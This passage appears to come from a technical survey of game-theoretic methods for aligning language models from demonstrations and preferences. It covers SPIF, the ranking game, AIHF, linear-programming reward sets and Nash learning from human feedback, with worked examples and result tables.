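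SPIF combines this penalty with the implicit reward, which turns the loss into a least-squares problem. Training moves β·log(π/π_k) towards 1/c on the expert's responses and towards −1/c on the model's own. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also uses a finite target. SPIF adds a penalty on the square of log(π/π_k) to keep successive policies close.

For the game with a linear link function, Li and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the averaged reward and policy after K rounds is at most of order R_max²/√K. They conclude that SPIF's smaller rewards give it a better guarantee. Part of this advantage is only a matter of units, because halving every reward halves the gap even if the policies stay the same. If both players' step sizes are adjusted to R_max, standard regret bounds limit the gap to the same fraction of R_max, however large R_max is. SPIF's more substantial benefit is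 that its best reward has a finite bound, unlike SPIN's. The theorem also applies to averages over rounds, whereas developers use the last model.

A bounded reward does not by itself keep the policy close to the previous policy, π_k. Li and colleagues trained SPIF with β = 0.001 and c = 2, so an implicit reward of 0.5 would require log(π/π_k) = 500, or a probability e^500 times as high as before. The additional term restricts the policy much more tightly. At its listed weight of 0.001, the loss for a response that only the expert gives is lowest when log(π/π_k) is about 1.

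### Experiments with the chi-squared version

Li and colleagues trained three language models on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with three rounds of self-play. They also tested SPACE, another successor to SPIN. The first three result columns in the next table give average accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and the last two give accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

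| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 63.2% | 72.9% | 84.9% | 33.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9% | 64.3% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 36.9% |
| SPIN | 64.8% | 64.5% | 73.4% | 86.3% | 39.1% |
| SPACE | 65.7% | 64.8% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 39.5% |
| SPIF | 66.7% | 65.5% | 74.0% | 88.6% | 40.4% |

SPIN was within 0.2 percentage points of supervised fine-tuning on the four-benchmark average for all three models, although it did better in mathematics. SPIF had the highest average in every column and led supervised fine-tuning by 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the four-benchmark average. The results cover five random seeds, and the consistent ordering is fairly good evidence that the new loss helps, but the gains are modest. The benchmarks measure correct answers, not how closely a model imitates the demonstrations.

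SPIF's training was also more stable. The size of SPIN's gradient started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. SPIF's implicit rewards were much smaller than SPIN's, which Li and colleagues take as support for their theory. But the implicit reward is proportional to β, and they ran SPIN with its original authors' settings, so the two sets of rewards may be on different scales.

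Removing the term that keeps successive policies close lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 71.9% to 70.1%. The other three scores fell by less than 0.4 points each. Without this term, SPIF's average would still be 66.0%, higher than SPACE's, so the term accounts for only part of the improvement. Setting the scale of the reward targets to c = 0.5 or c = 8 gave worse results than c = 2.

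In a longer run with Qwen3-4B, the average score stopped improving after the third of six rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to a limit of the game: once the policy matches the expert, every reward function rates them equally on average, so further rounds change nothing. The plateau is consistent with this explanation, but a model of this size could also stop improving before it matches the expert. To do better than the demonstrations, a learner needs other information about what is good, such as Syed and Schapire's assumption about the features or human comparisons of the model's own responses.

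## Demonstrations and preferences in one game

Demonstrations and comparisons provide different information about the reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. An expert always answers *a*, while annotators have compared only *b* with *c* and preferred *b*. IRL on the demonstrations ranks *a* highest but lowers the rewards of *b* and *c* together, so the learned reward doesn't show which is the better fallback when a policy fails to produce *a*. A reward model trained only on the comparisons ranks *b* above *c*, but it could score *a* below both because r(*a*) is undetermined. Both datasets are needed to obtain the order *a*, *b*, *c*.

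Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* that even unlimited expert data would not rank all trajectories, because it never shows which of two poor ones is worse. Pairwise comparisons could rank them all, but a complicated reward would require very many of them.

The game described so far can use both datasets, since the comparisons enter through L(r) and the expert can serve as the baseline. One can also convert the demonstrations into comparisons.

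### Turning demonstrations into rankings

Sikchi and colleagues do this by treating a demonstration as a ranking, in which the expert's behaviour is better than the current policy's. A comparison ranks two recorded behaviours in the same way. The reward player receives a list of rankings and minimises a loss that measures how badly the reward fits them. The policy player maximises its expected reward. Different rankings and losses give different methods:

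| Rankings | Reward player's loss | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Expert above current policy | Supremum loss, E_π r − E_E r | Classical IRL |
| Recorded trajectories, ranked in advance | Bradley–Terry | T-REX |
| Either or both | L_k | The ranking game's own algorithm |

With the supremum loss, the reward player maximizes the gap between the expert's return and the policy's over the reward class, which is the imitation game of the previous section. T-REX, introduced by Daniel Brown and colleagues in 2019, fits a reward to ranked trajectories, which may all be mediocre, and then trains a policy to maximize that reward. Its rankings don't involve the current policy, so the reward player's problem stays the same as the policy changes, and the game reduces to these two stages.

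Of these methods, only classical IRL is a min-max game. In the others, the reward player is trained to fit the rankings rather than to lower the policy's value, so one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Sikchi and colleagues therefore call the ranking game general-sum. The earlier theorem on exchanging min and max does not apply to it.

### The loss L_k

The supremum loss suits a comparison between an expert and a learner, but it has no natural way to use a ranking of two mediocre behaviours. Sikchi and colleagues replace it with a regression:

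L_k(r) = average over ranked pairs of [E_worse r² + E_better (r − k)²].

The loss pulls rewards towards 0 on the worse behaviour and towards k on the better one. Where both behaviours include the same response, the two targets conflict and the best reward is a compromise. If the only ranking puts the expert above the policy, this compromise is

r(y) = k·π_E(y)/(π_E(y) + π(y)).

With k = 10, for example:

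| Response | Expert's probability | Policy's probability | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| c | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The expert's average reward is 7.4 and the policy's is 2.6. The difference of 4.8 would reach the intended 10 only if the two never gave the same response. Moving probability from c to a raises the policy's average reward, but the policy should not move all the way to a. If it always answered a, the next reward would be 4.4 for a and 10 for b, and a full best response would switch entirely to b. Gradual updates avoid this cycle.

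For this single ranking, subtracting k/2 from every reward turns L_k into −k·(E_E r − E_π r) + E_E r² + E_π r², plus a constant. The shift does not affect the policy in tasks of fixed length, and the result is the IRL objective from the previous section with the squared penalty of LS-IQ and SPIF. Unlike that objective, L_k also accepts rankings that do not involve the expert.

Those extra rankings need their own targets. In a chain of three behaviours, the plain loss would pull the middle one towards both 0 and k, so Sikchi and colleagues assign increasing targets such as 0, 5 and 10. These targets add information that is not in the rankings, which do not show whether the middle behaviour is nearer the top or the bottom.

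Extra rankings can also blur the distinction between the expert and the policy. If the example also includes a middle behaviour that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and its target is 5, the best rewards become 7.1, 5 and 1.25, and the expert's lead shrinks from 4.8 to 3.5. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but expect informative rankings to make up for it by guiding the policy better while it learns.

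### How close the policy gets to the expert

Their main theorem covers the case with only the expert ranking. Let J be a policy's total discounted reward under the true reward function, with discount rate γ. The true reward is at most R_E and the learned one at most R_max. Let ε_π be the amount by which the policy falls short of the best value for the learned reward, and ε_r the reward player's error from having finite samples. The proof gives

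|J(expert) − J(policy)| ≤ 4·R_E·√([(1 − γ)·ε_π + 4·R_max·√(2ε_r)]/k)/(1 − γ).

It has three steps:

- The policy is nearly optimal for the learned reward, so the expert can beat it by at most ε_π under that reward.
- The learned reward is close to the ideal one, k·π_E/(π_E + π), on average over both behaviours. The expert's lead under the ideal reward is therefore small too.
- That lead equals k times a divergence between the two behaviours. A small divergence means that they differ little in how often they take each action in each state, and then no reward bounded by R_E can separate them by much.

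The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and R_E, R_max and k all equal to 1, no policy can fall more than 100 short of the expert. Yet even with perfect policy optimisation, the bound drops below 100 only when ε_r is below about 0.00012. Sampling errors of this kind usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as much data. The bound is tightest when k equals R_max, but in the experiments learning was faster with intermediate values of k.

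### Two choices of leader

Sikchi and colleagues derive two algorithms, one in which the policy leads and one in which the reward leads. When the policy leads, the algorithm trains the reward almost to convergence to rank the expert above the current policy, then updates the policy for a few steps. When the reward leads, it changes slowly because it must also rank the expert above all earlier policies, and the policy trains for longer between reward updates.

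Both algorithms leave out the indirect part of the leader's gradient, which generally matters when the players' objectives differ. The omission does little harm here if the policy leads and the reward player responds exactly. For each response y, the policy's gradient is r(y) with the reward held fixed, and the full gradient is r(y)²/k. Since rewards are never negative, the responses have the same order under both gradients.

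The main tests used simulated robots in a hard version of imitation, where the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions. Each method received one expert trajectory and 2 million steps of practice. The table gives final performance as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over five runs. GAIfO is GAIL adapted to this setting, and OPOLO and f-IRL are later competing methods. The methods in the rows marked "imitation game" keep the classical objective but use the leader-follower schedules.

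| Method | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | 81.1 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 40.5 |
| OPOLO | 89.6 | 93.4 | 24.9 | 75.2 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| Imitation game, policy leads | 86.5 | 82.4 | 94.5 | 85.9 |
| Imitation game, reward leads | 92.3 | 78.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| L_k, policy leads | 87.1 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| L_k, reward leads | 99.3 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 96.3 |

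Most of the improvement over GAIfO appears before L_k is added, so it probably comes more from the training schedule and the underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm than from the loss. Adding L_k contributes about 6 to 8 more points.

These runs used no human preferences. The extra rankings came from blending expert and learner trajectories, with a half-and-half blend given a target of k/2. The resulting ranking is correct if the true reward is linear in the state features. Otherwise, the blending smooths the learned reward.

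Sikchi and colleagues tested recorded preferences on two harder tasks: opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen in a robotic hand. They took ten trajectories from another agent's training run and ranked them by the true reward. The ranking game came close to the expert on both tasks when it used these rankings, but neither it nor the earlier imitation methods could solve either task without them. T-REX, which had preferences that included the expert's trajectory but no online comparison with the expert, also fell short. This is good evidence that demonstrations and preferences complement each other, at least when the rankings are reliable. On the door task, the method tolerated noise in up to 60% of the preferences.

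The choice of leader affected how quickly the policy adapted when conditions changed during training. After the experimenters switched the Hopper's goal from hopping forwards to hopping backwards, the policy-led version adapted faster, because the reward-led version still had to fit rankings from the old task. When they made the robot 20% heavier, the reward-led version recovered faster.

### One likelihood for both datasets

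Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, keep the two kinds of data separate and look for a reward that explains both. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who proposed SPIF.) Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), has two levels. In the notation used here, the upper level chooses r to maximise

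w₁·E_E log π_r − L(r),

and the lower level requires π_r to be the best policy for r, with the usual KL penalty. The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, the second is the log-likelihood of the comparisons, and w₁ sets their relative weight.

This is the min-max game of the earlier sections with the expert as the baseline. The previous section showed that −β·E_E log π_r equals the value term under the policy's best response, up to a constant. Maximising the AIHF objective is therefore the same as solving

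min over r, max over π of L(r) + η·[E_π r − E_E r − β·KL(π, π_ref)], with η = w₁/β.

The identity holds under the same conditions as in pure IRL. Unlike the ranking game, AIHF in this form really is a min-max problem.

Several known methods follow from it:

- **Two-stage training.** With w₁ = 0, the upper level only fits the comparisons. The policy no longer affects the reward, and the two levels separate into reward modelling and reinforcement learning.
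- **DPO-type losses.** Make the DPO substitution, and drop the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. The result is the DPO loss plus w₁ times the supervised loss on demonstrations, which is regularized preference optimization (RPO). Setting w₁ = 0 leaves DPO.
- **Self-play.** Replace the likelihood of the demonstrations with a logistic comparison between the expert's response and the policy's own, and make the same substitution. This gives the SPIN loss on demonstrations plus the DPO loss on comparisons. Zeng and colleagues identify it with an existing method called Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC).

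The full algorithm keeps a separate reward model and alternates between updating the policy and the reward model, as in the joint training described earlier. In each round, it first improves the policy on the current reward, for example with PPO. It then updates the reward model using one expert response, one response from the policy and one recorded comparison. This update raises the scores of the expert's response and the comparison's winner, and lowers the scores of the policy's response and the loser.

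Li, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point, which need not be the best solution when the reward is a neural network.

### Pooling evidence or adding rewards

Li, Zeng and colleagues use a case with two responses, a and b, and β = 1 to explain why joint training should do better than fine-tuning on the demonstrations and then running RLHF. Joint training starts from a uniform reference policy and in effect pools the counts, so a's probability is its share of all demonstrations and comparison wins. Two-stage training uses the policy fitted to the demonstrations as its reference and multiplies that policy's odds of a by the odds from the comparisons. The first two rows below are their examples, and the other two apply the same formulas to new counts.

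| Demonstrations (a, b) | Comparison wins (a, b) | Joint training, probability of a | Two-stage training, probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 6, 4 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 6, 4 | 50, 50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50, 50 | 10, 0 | 0.55 | 1 |

In the examples, the two responses are equally good, so the correct probability for each is 0.50. Two-stage training lets the small, noisy dataset shift the result as much as if it were large, while pooling weights each dataset by its size.

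The argument assumes that demonstrators and annotators choose at the same rates, and that a good policy reproduces those rates. In the last row, the rates differ. All ten annotators preferred a, which is strong evidence that a is better, but pooling barely moves the policy because the demonstrators wrote both answers equally often. A developer who wants the best answer rather than a typical one would do better here with the two-stage result or a lower w₁. Pooling is safer when comparisons are few and demonstrators choose carefully.

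### Results for AIHF

The smaller experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The larger experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat. The resulting models were scored by their average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics.

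| Method | 1B, 5,000 comparisons | 1B, 10,000 comparisons | 7B, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2% |
| IPO | 0.62 | 0.65 | 62.1% |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.4% |
| Two-stage RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 | 61.7% |
| AIHF, DPO-type loss | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |
| AIHF, self-play loss | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.5% |
| AIHF, full algorithm | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8% |

At 1 billion parameters, the full algorithm clearly performs best. Doubling the comparisons raised the RLHF score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02, which is consistent with demonstrations making up for scarce comparisons. The two losses without a reward model gained much less from the same data. As in the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, a separate reward model appears to help.

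The 7-billion-parameter results are less decisive. The full algorithm leads its DPO-type shortcut by only half a point, and more than half of its 1.6-point lead over DPO comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. The RLHF entry is a published model, Zephyr-7B-beta, so the comparison with RLHF is not controlled. PPO was too demanding for the available hardware, so the policy step used online DPO instead.

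Results for different values of w₁ also leave the source of the gain unclear. With the DPO-type loss, the average score rose from 63.5% to 63.8% to 64.3% as w₁ fell from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the improvement over the baselines is robust to this choice, but the method did best when the demonstrations had the least weight. With no weight on them, it would be DPO, which scored 63.2%. Either a very small amount of imitation is ideal, or other differences in training account for part of the gain over DPO.

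The learned reward models give more direct evidence about the data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, adding demonstrations raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. The whole gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell by about a point in both chat categories and hardly changed on safety. Zeng and colleagues still report these figures in October 2026. They explain that the losing responses in the demonstration pairs came from the base model. The comparison therefore tests the benefit of the extra data without alternating updates to the reward and policy.

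In experiments with simulated robots, the comparisons came entirely from low- and medium-quality behaviour. In the Hopper task, the preferred trajectories averaged about 3,025 points and the rejected ones 2,345, while the demonstrations averaged 3,560. RLHF and inverse preference learning both started from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, but RLHF barely improved on it. AIHF started from a random policy and finished above both on this task and two others. This set-up favours a method that can also learn its reward from the expert demonstrations.

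### A set of rewards instead of one

AIHF and the ranking game both return a single reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, estimate the whole set of rewards that agree with the data. Finding the best policy in a known environment with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. By the optimality test for linear programs, the expert's policy is optimal for a reward r exactly when each state can be assigned a value such that no action achieves more than the value of its state, and the expert's total reward equals the value of its starting states. These conditions are linear in the rewards and state values together, so the rewards that satisfy them form a convex set with flat sides.

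Each comparison adds another linear constraint, that the loser's total reward may exceed the winner's by at most ε_r. The combined method keeps the rewards that satisfy these constraints and make the expert optimal to within ε_g, a slack that allows for sampling error.

In the example that opened this section, with no slack, the set contains every reward between −1 and 1 with r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c). That includes r = 0 for all three, which satisfies every constraint but cannot distinguish one policy from another. To avoid such degenerate rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that maximises the expert's lead over a poor policy, such as one that chooses at random. This rule assigns 1 to a and −1 to both b and c, which loses the annotators' preference for b over c. Requiring b to beat c by a margin of 0.5 preserves that preference, with rewards of 1, −0.5 and −1. Kim and colleagues suggest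 setting such margins from graded feedback, in which annotators also indicate how strongly they prefer one trajectory.

The approach needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, but hard constraints handle disagreement poorly. If 75% of annotators prefer a to b and 25% prefer b to a, the constraints in both directions force the rewards of a and b to differ by at most ε_r. One dissenting vote in a thousand would have the same effect, whereas maximum likelihood would distinguish the two cases.

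Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for each kind of data. With N demonstrations in an environment of S states and A actions, the expert is optimal to within an error of order √(SA/N) under any reward in the estimated set. This holds relative to policies that take each action in each state at most a fixed multiple as often as the expert does. For pairwise comparisons, the guarantee limits how often a reward in the set violates the constraint on a new pair. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the limit is 3.9%.

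The second guarantee can hold only for a reward fixed before the comparisons are drawn. Suppose there are a million unrelated pairs of trajectories and 1,000 recorded comparisons. The reward class then includes a reward that agrees with all the recorded comparisons and is wrong about every other pair. A developer who selects a reward after seeing the data needs a bound that also depends on the size of the reward class.

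The experiments use small environments with 10 states and 2 actions, whose true rewards are 1.0 and 0.9 in every state. Across 200 random environments per sample size, linear programming generally recovered the optimal behaviour more accurately than maximum likelihood. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations reduced the error further, and graded feedback helped most. However, the simulated annotators always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, which suits hard constraints and violates the Bradley–Terry model.

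### Three meanings of "generalises"

All three papers present their framework as unifying earlier methods, but the claims differ in strength.

AIHF generalizes two-stage training in the strongest sense, because setting w₁ to 0 leaves exactly the two-stage problem and therefore the same optimum. Anything proved about AIHF's solutions for every w₁ ≥ 0 then applies to two-stage training too.

The claim that the special case has the same loss is weaker, because AIHF yields the formulas of DPO and RPO only after the constraint that ties the policy to a reward is dropped. As with DPO itself, dropping the constraint can change the optimum when the reward class is narrow, and the experiments suggest that the results differ in practice.

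The ranking game and its special cases mostly share a template that leaves the loss open. Choosing the supremum loss gives the exact problem that classical IRL solves, and choosing the Bradley–Terry loss gives the one that T-REX solves. But no value of k in the range that Sikchi and colleagues allow turns L_k into either loss, so their bound on the distance to the expert does not extend to those methods. Similarly, the convergence proof by Li, Zeng and colleagues does not cover the self-play version of AIHF, because that version replaces the likelihood term used in the proof.

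Kim and colleagues also fit both kinds of data into one template, by turning demonstrations and comparisons into linear constraints. With only one kind of constraint, the template reduces to their own method for that kind of data, not to maximum-likelihood IRL or RLHF. This can change the inferred rewards. Suppose an expert answers a 75% of the time and b 25%, and there are no comparisons. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, AIHF fits this split by making a's reward log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than b's. Linear programming without slack requires the expert to be optimal, so the two rewards must be equal because the expert uses both answers.

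## Preferences that no reward explains, and games between two policies

Almost every method so far assumes that a single reward function underlies the comparisons. A reward places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so, as Zeng and colleagues explain, it can only represent transitive preferences. This means that anyone who prefers y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃ must also prefer y₁ to y₃. A group of annotators can violate this even if each member satisfies it.

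### Three annotators and a cycle

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three annotators and three responses.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| Second | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Third | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

The first and third annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, the second and third prefer y₂ to y₃, and the first and second prefer y₃ to y₁. An annotator picked at random therefore holds each of these three preferences with probability 2/3. The majority preferences form a cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers have observed such cycles in both human feedback and judgements by language models.

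No reward can match these preferences, because it would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁). A reward player that uses the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them, and its fit depends on which pairs are in the dataset. The next table shows the best fit for large datasets, with the lowest reward set to 0.

| Comparisons in the dataset | r(y₁) | r(y₂) | r(y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
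| Only y₁ with y₂, and y₂ with y₃ | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only y₂ with y₃, and y₃ with y₁ | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Pairs sampled with y₁ twice as likely as y₂ or y₃ | 0.17 | 0 | 0.34 |

In the first row, the reward is the same for every response, so the predicted preference probability is 1/2 for every pair. The preference loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, while a model with the correct probabilities would reach 0.637. Because the rewards are equal, the second stage of RLHF leaves the policy at π_ref. In each of the other rows, the top-ranked response loses two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other responses.

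Munos and colleagues prove that when both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, the fitted reward reproduces each response's average win rate against that distribution. This explains the last row, where y₃ scores highest because its most common opponent is y₁, which it usually beats. If the policy then shifts towards y₃ and developers collect new comparisons from it, y₃ becomes the most common opponent and the refitted reward favours y₂. Repeated rounds of RLHF can therefore cycle through the responses without settling.

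### An adversarial reward from the wrong class

Making the reward player pessimistic does not solve this. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 comparisons of y₁ with y₂ and 1,000 of y₂ with y₃, but none of y₃ with y₁. The best fit gives y₁ a reward 1.39 higher than y₃, which predicts that annotators would prefer y₁ in 80% of direct comparisons, but they actually prefer it in 33%.

With confidence-set pessimism and the margin ζ = 3 from the earlier example, the least favourable reward still puts y₁ above y₃ by 1.15, which predicts that y₁ is preferred 76% of the time. Collecting more comparisons of the same two pairs only shrinks the confidence set around the wrong answer. The usual coverage check does not reveal the problem, because all three responses appear in the data and, under the Bradley–Terry model, two of the reward differences determine the third.

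The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for the pessimistic game assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. If no reward describes the annotators' preferences, no reward class meets this condition, however large the neural network. The reward player searches for the worst case only among rewards, so it cannot account for a preference cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁.

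### A game whose payoff is the chance of winning

The alternative is to learn preferences directly. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′. It is an ordinary classifier, and nothing forces its outputs to agree with a single scale. For two policies, P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′. The game is

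max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Both players are now policies, and their payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with first considering this form of the problem. Munos and colleagues call their version Nash learning from human feedback because its solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is also a saddle point. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people, the same solution is called a minimax winner.

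The cyclic example is small enough to solve by hand. Let the policy give y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its chance of winning is

- 1/2 + (p₃ − p₂)/6 against y₁,
- 1/2 + (p₁ − p₃)/6 against y₂,
- 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/6 against y₃.

The three numbers always average 1/2, so the lowest can reach 1/2 only if all three are equal, which requires p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1/3. The uniform mixture is therefore the only equilibrium. It wins half the time against any opponent, whereas a policy that always answers y₁ wins only a third of the time against y₃.

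If the three types of annotator are not equally common, the equilibrium shifts gradually. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives the general formula for when each type makes up less than half of the annotators: y₁ has probability 1 − 2α₃, y₂ has 1 − 2α₁ and y₃ has 1 − 2α₂, where α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of annotators whose favourites are y₁, y₂ and y₃.

| Shares α₁, α₂, α₃ | Nash equilibrium | Reward fitted to balanced data, no KL penalty |
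|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | always y₁ |
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | always y₂ |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | always y₁ |

When one annotator in a hundred changes type between the first two rows, the reward-maximising policy switches completely, while the equilibrium hardly changes. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that the equilibrium fits a diverse population better. A KL penalty would make the reward-based policy change less abruptly, so the contrast is sharpest when β is small.

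Maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning can differ even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the rewards of three responses are 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet annotators prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time, because a very high reward can raise the average a great deal but cannot raise the probability of winning a comparison above 1.

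### One policy playing against itself

Training two language models against each other takes a lot of memory and can be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model is enough. The two players face the same problem with their roles reversed. If they start from the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, they make the same updates and stay identical, so the second need not be stored.

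The resulting method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), samples several responses from the current policy π_t, compares them with each other and uses each response's win rate as its reward. For single responses the exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_t(y)·exp(s·P(y ≻ π_t)),

where s is the step size. Any algorithm with low regret would also work, and the average of the policies over T rounds is then an approximate minimax winner, with an error of at most twice the regret divided by T. The error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, it shrinks at the faster rate of 1/T, so a developer loses little by using SPO when preferences are in fact simple.

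As in the reward–policy game, the guarantee covers the average policy, not the last one. In the cyclic example, y₃ has the highest win rate against a policy that favours y₁. Once the policy shifts to y₃, y₂ has the highest win rate, and then y₁ does again. The practical version of SPO keeps the single policy that does best on validation data instead of the theorem's mixture.

Munos and colleagues obtain convergence of the last policy by adding a KL penalty for each player:

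max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π, π_ref) + β·KL(π′, π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Nash-MD trains the current policy π_t against a blend proportional to π_t^(1 − sβ)·π_ref^(sβ). After T rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds. The bound assumes that P is known exactly and that every probability can be set separately.

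*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with shared parameters, which is closer to practice. It shows that simple self-play by policy gradient is equivalent to an online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO). The last policy converges with high probability, but the analysis suggests that the method may be unstable, and the paper proposes a stabilised algorithm, Nash Prox.

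Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three simulated populations whose combined preferences form a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly over a range of population shares. A reward model continually updated on fresh comparisons usually led to a policy that always chose the same option. On simulated control tasks where the true reward determined every comparison, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When they flipped some of the labels at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They attribute the worse results to the fact that the reward model can average out noise, while SPO cannot when it uses the raw comparisons.

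Munos and colleagues applied Nash-MD to summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, whose opponent gave a weight of 0.125 to the starting model, beat the RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons and beat every other model in the test. The model trained by pure self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and the one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that the Nash and RLHF models relied on different learned models of preference and that they tuned neither method thoroughly. Comparing the results of training against different opponents is more informative, because those runs shared a preference model and training settings.

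### How the two games compare

The opponent in the policy game plays a similar part to the reward player. For a fixed opponent π′, define r(y) = P(y ≻ π′). The policy player then faces the same problem as in the second stage of RLHF, so its best response is again π_r. In min-max order, the regularised game becomes

min over π′, max over π of β·KL(π′, π_ref) + E_π r − β·KL(π, π_ref), with r(y) = P(y ≻ π′).

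The opponent chooses a reward by choosing which responses to compete with, and its KL penalty replaces the preference loss L(r). These rewards lie between 0 and 1, and mixing two opponents averages their rewards. The set of possible rewards is therefore bounded and convex, so the order of play doesn't matter as long as both players can choose any policy. The game needs no baseline because a win rate has a fixed zero point.

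At the equilibrium, the opponent is the policy itself. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write this as a fixed point, which in the notation used here is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

In the cyclic example, suppose that β = 0.1 and π_ref gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A reward fitted to balanced data leaves these probabilities unchanged. At the equilibrium they are about 0.63, 0.07 and 0.30, because y₃ usually beats y₁, the response that π_ref produces most often.

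When the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, the best policy under the reward is also a minimax winner. With a penalty, the two games generally have different solutions. For example, with two responses, a uniform π_ref and β = 1, if annotators prefer *a* to *b* 75% of the time, RLHF chooses *a* with probability 0.75 and the policy game chooses it with probability 0.56. Even if annotators always prefer *a*, its probability in the policy game rises only to 0.62, because a win rate cannot exceed 1. Like IPO, the policy game therefore avoids the infinite rewards that unanimous comparisons produce.

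A pessimistic reward player chooses another reward that could explain the same comparisons, whereas an opposing policy chooses responses that would win under the preference model. The policy game removes the assumption that a single scale ranks all responses, but it treats the preference model as correct and so gives no protection against errors in that model.

The game between two policies also has no direct connection to inverse reinforcement learning, because there is no reward to infer and a demonstration contains no comparison. Self-play on demonstrations can supply the comparison only by assuming that the expert's response is preferred to the policy's.

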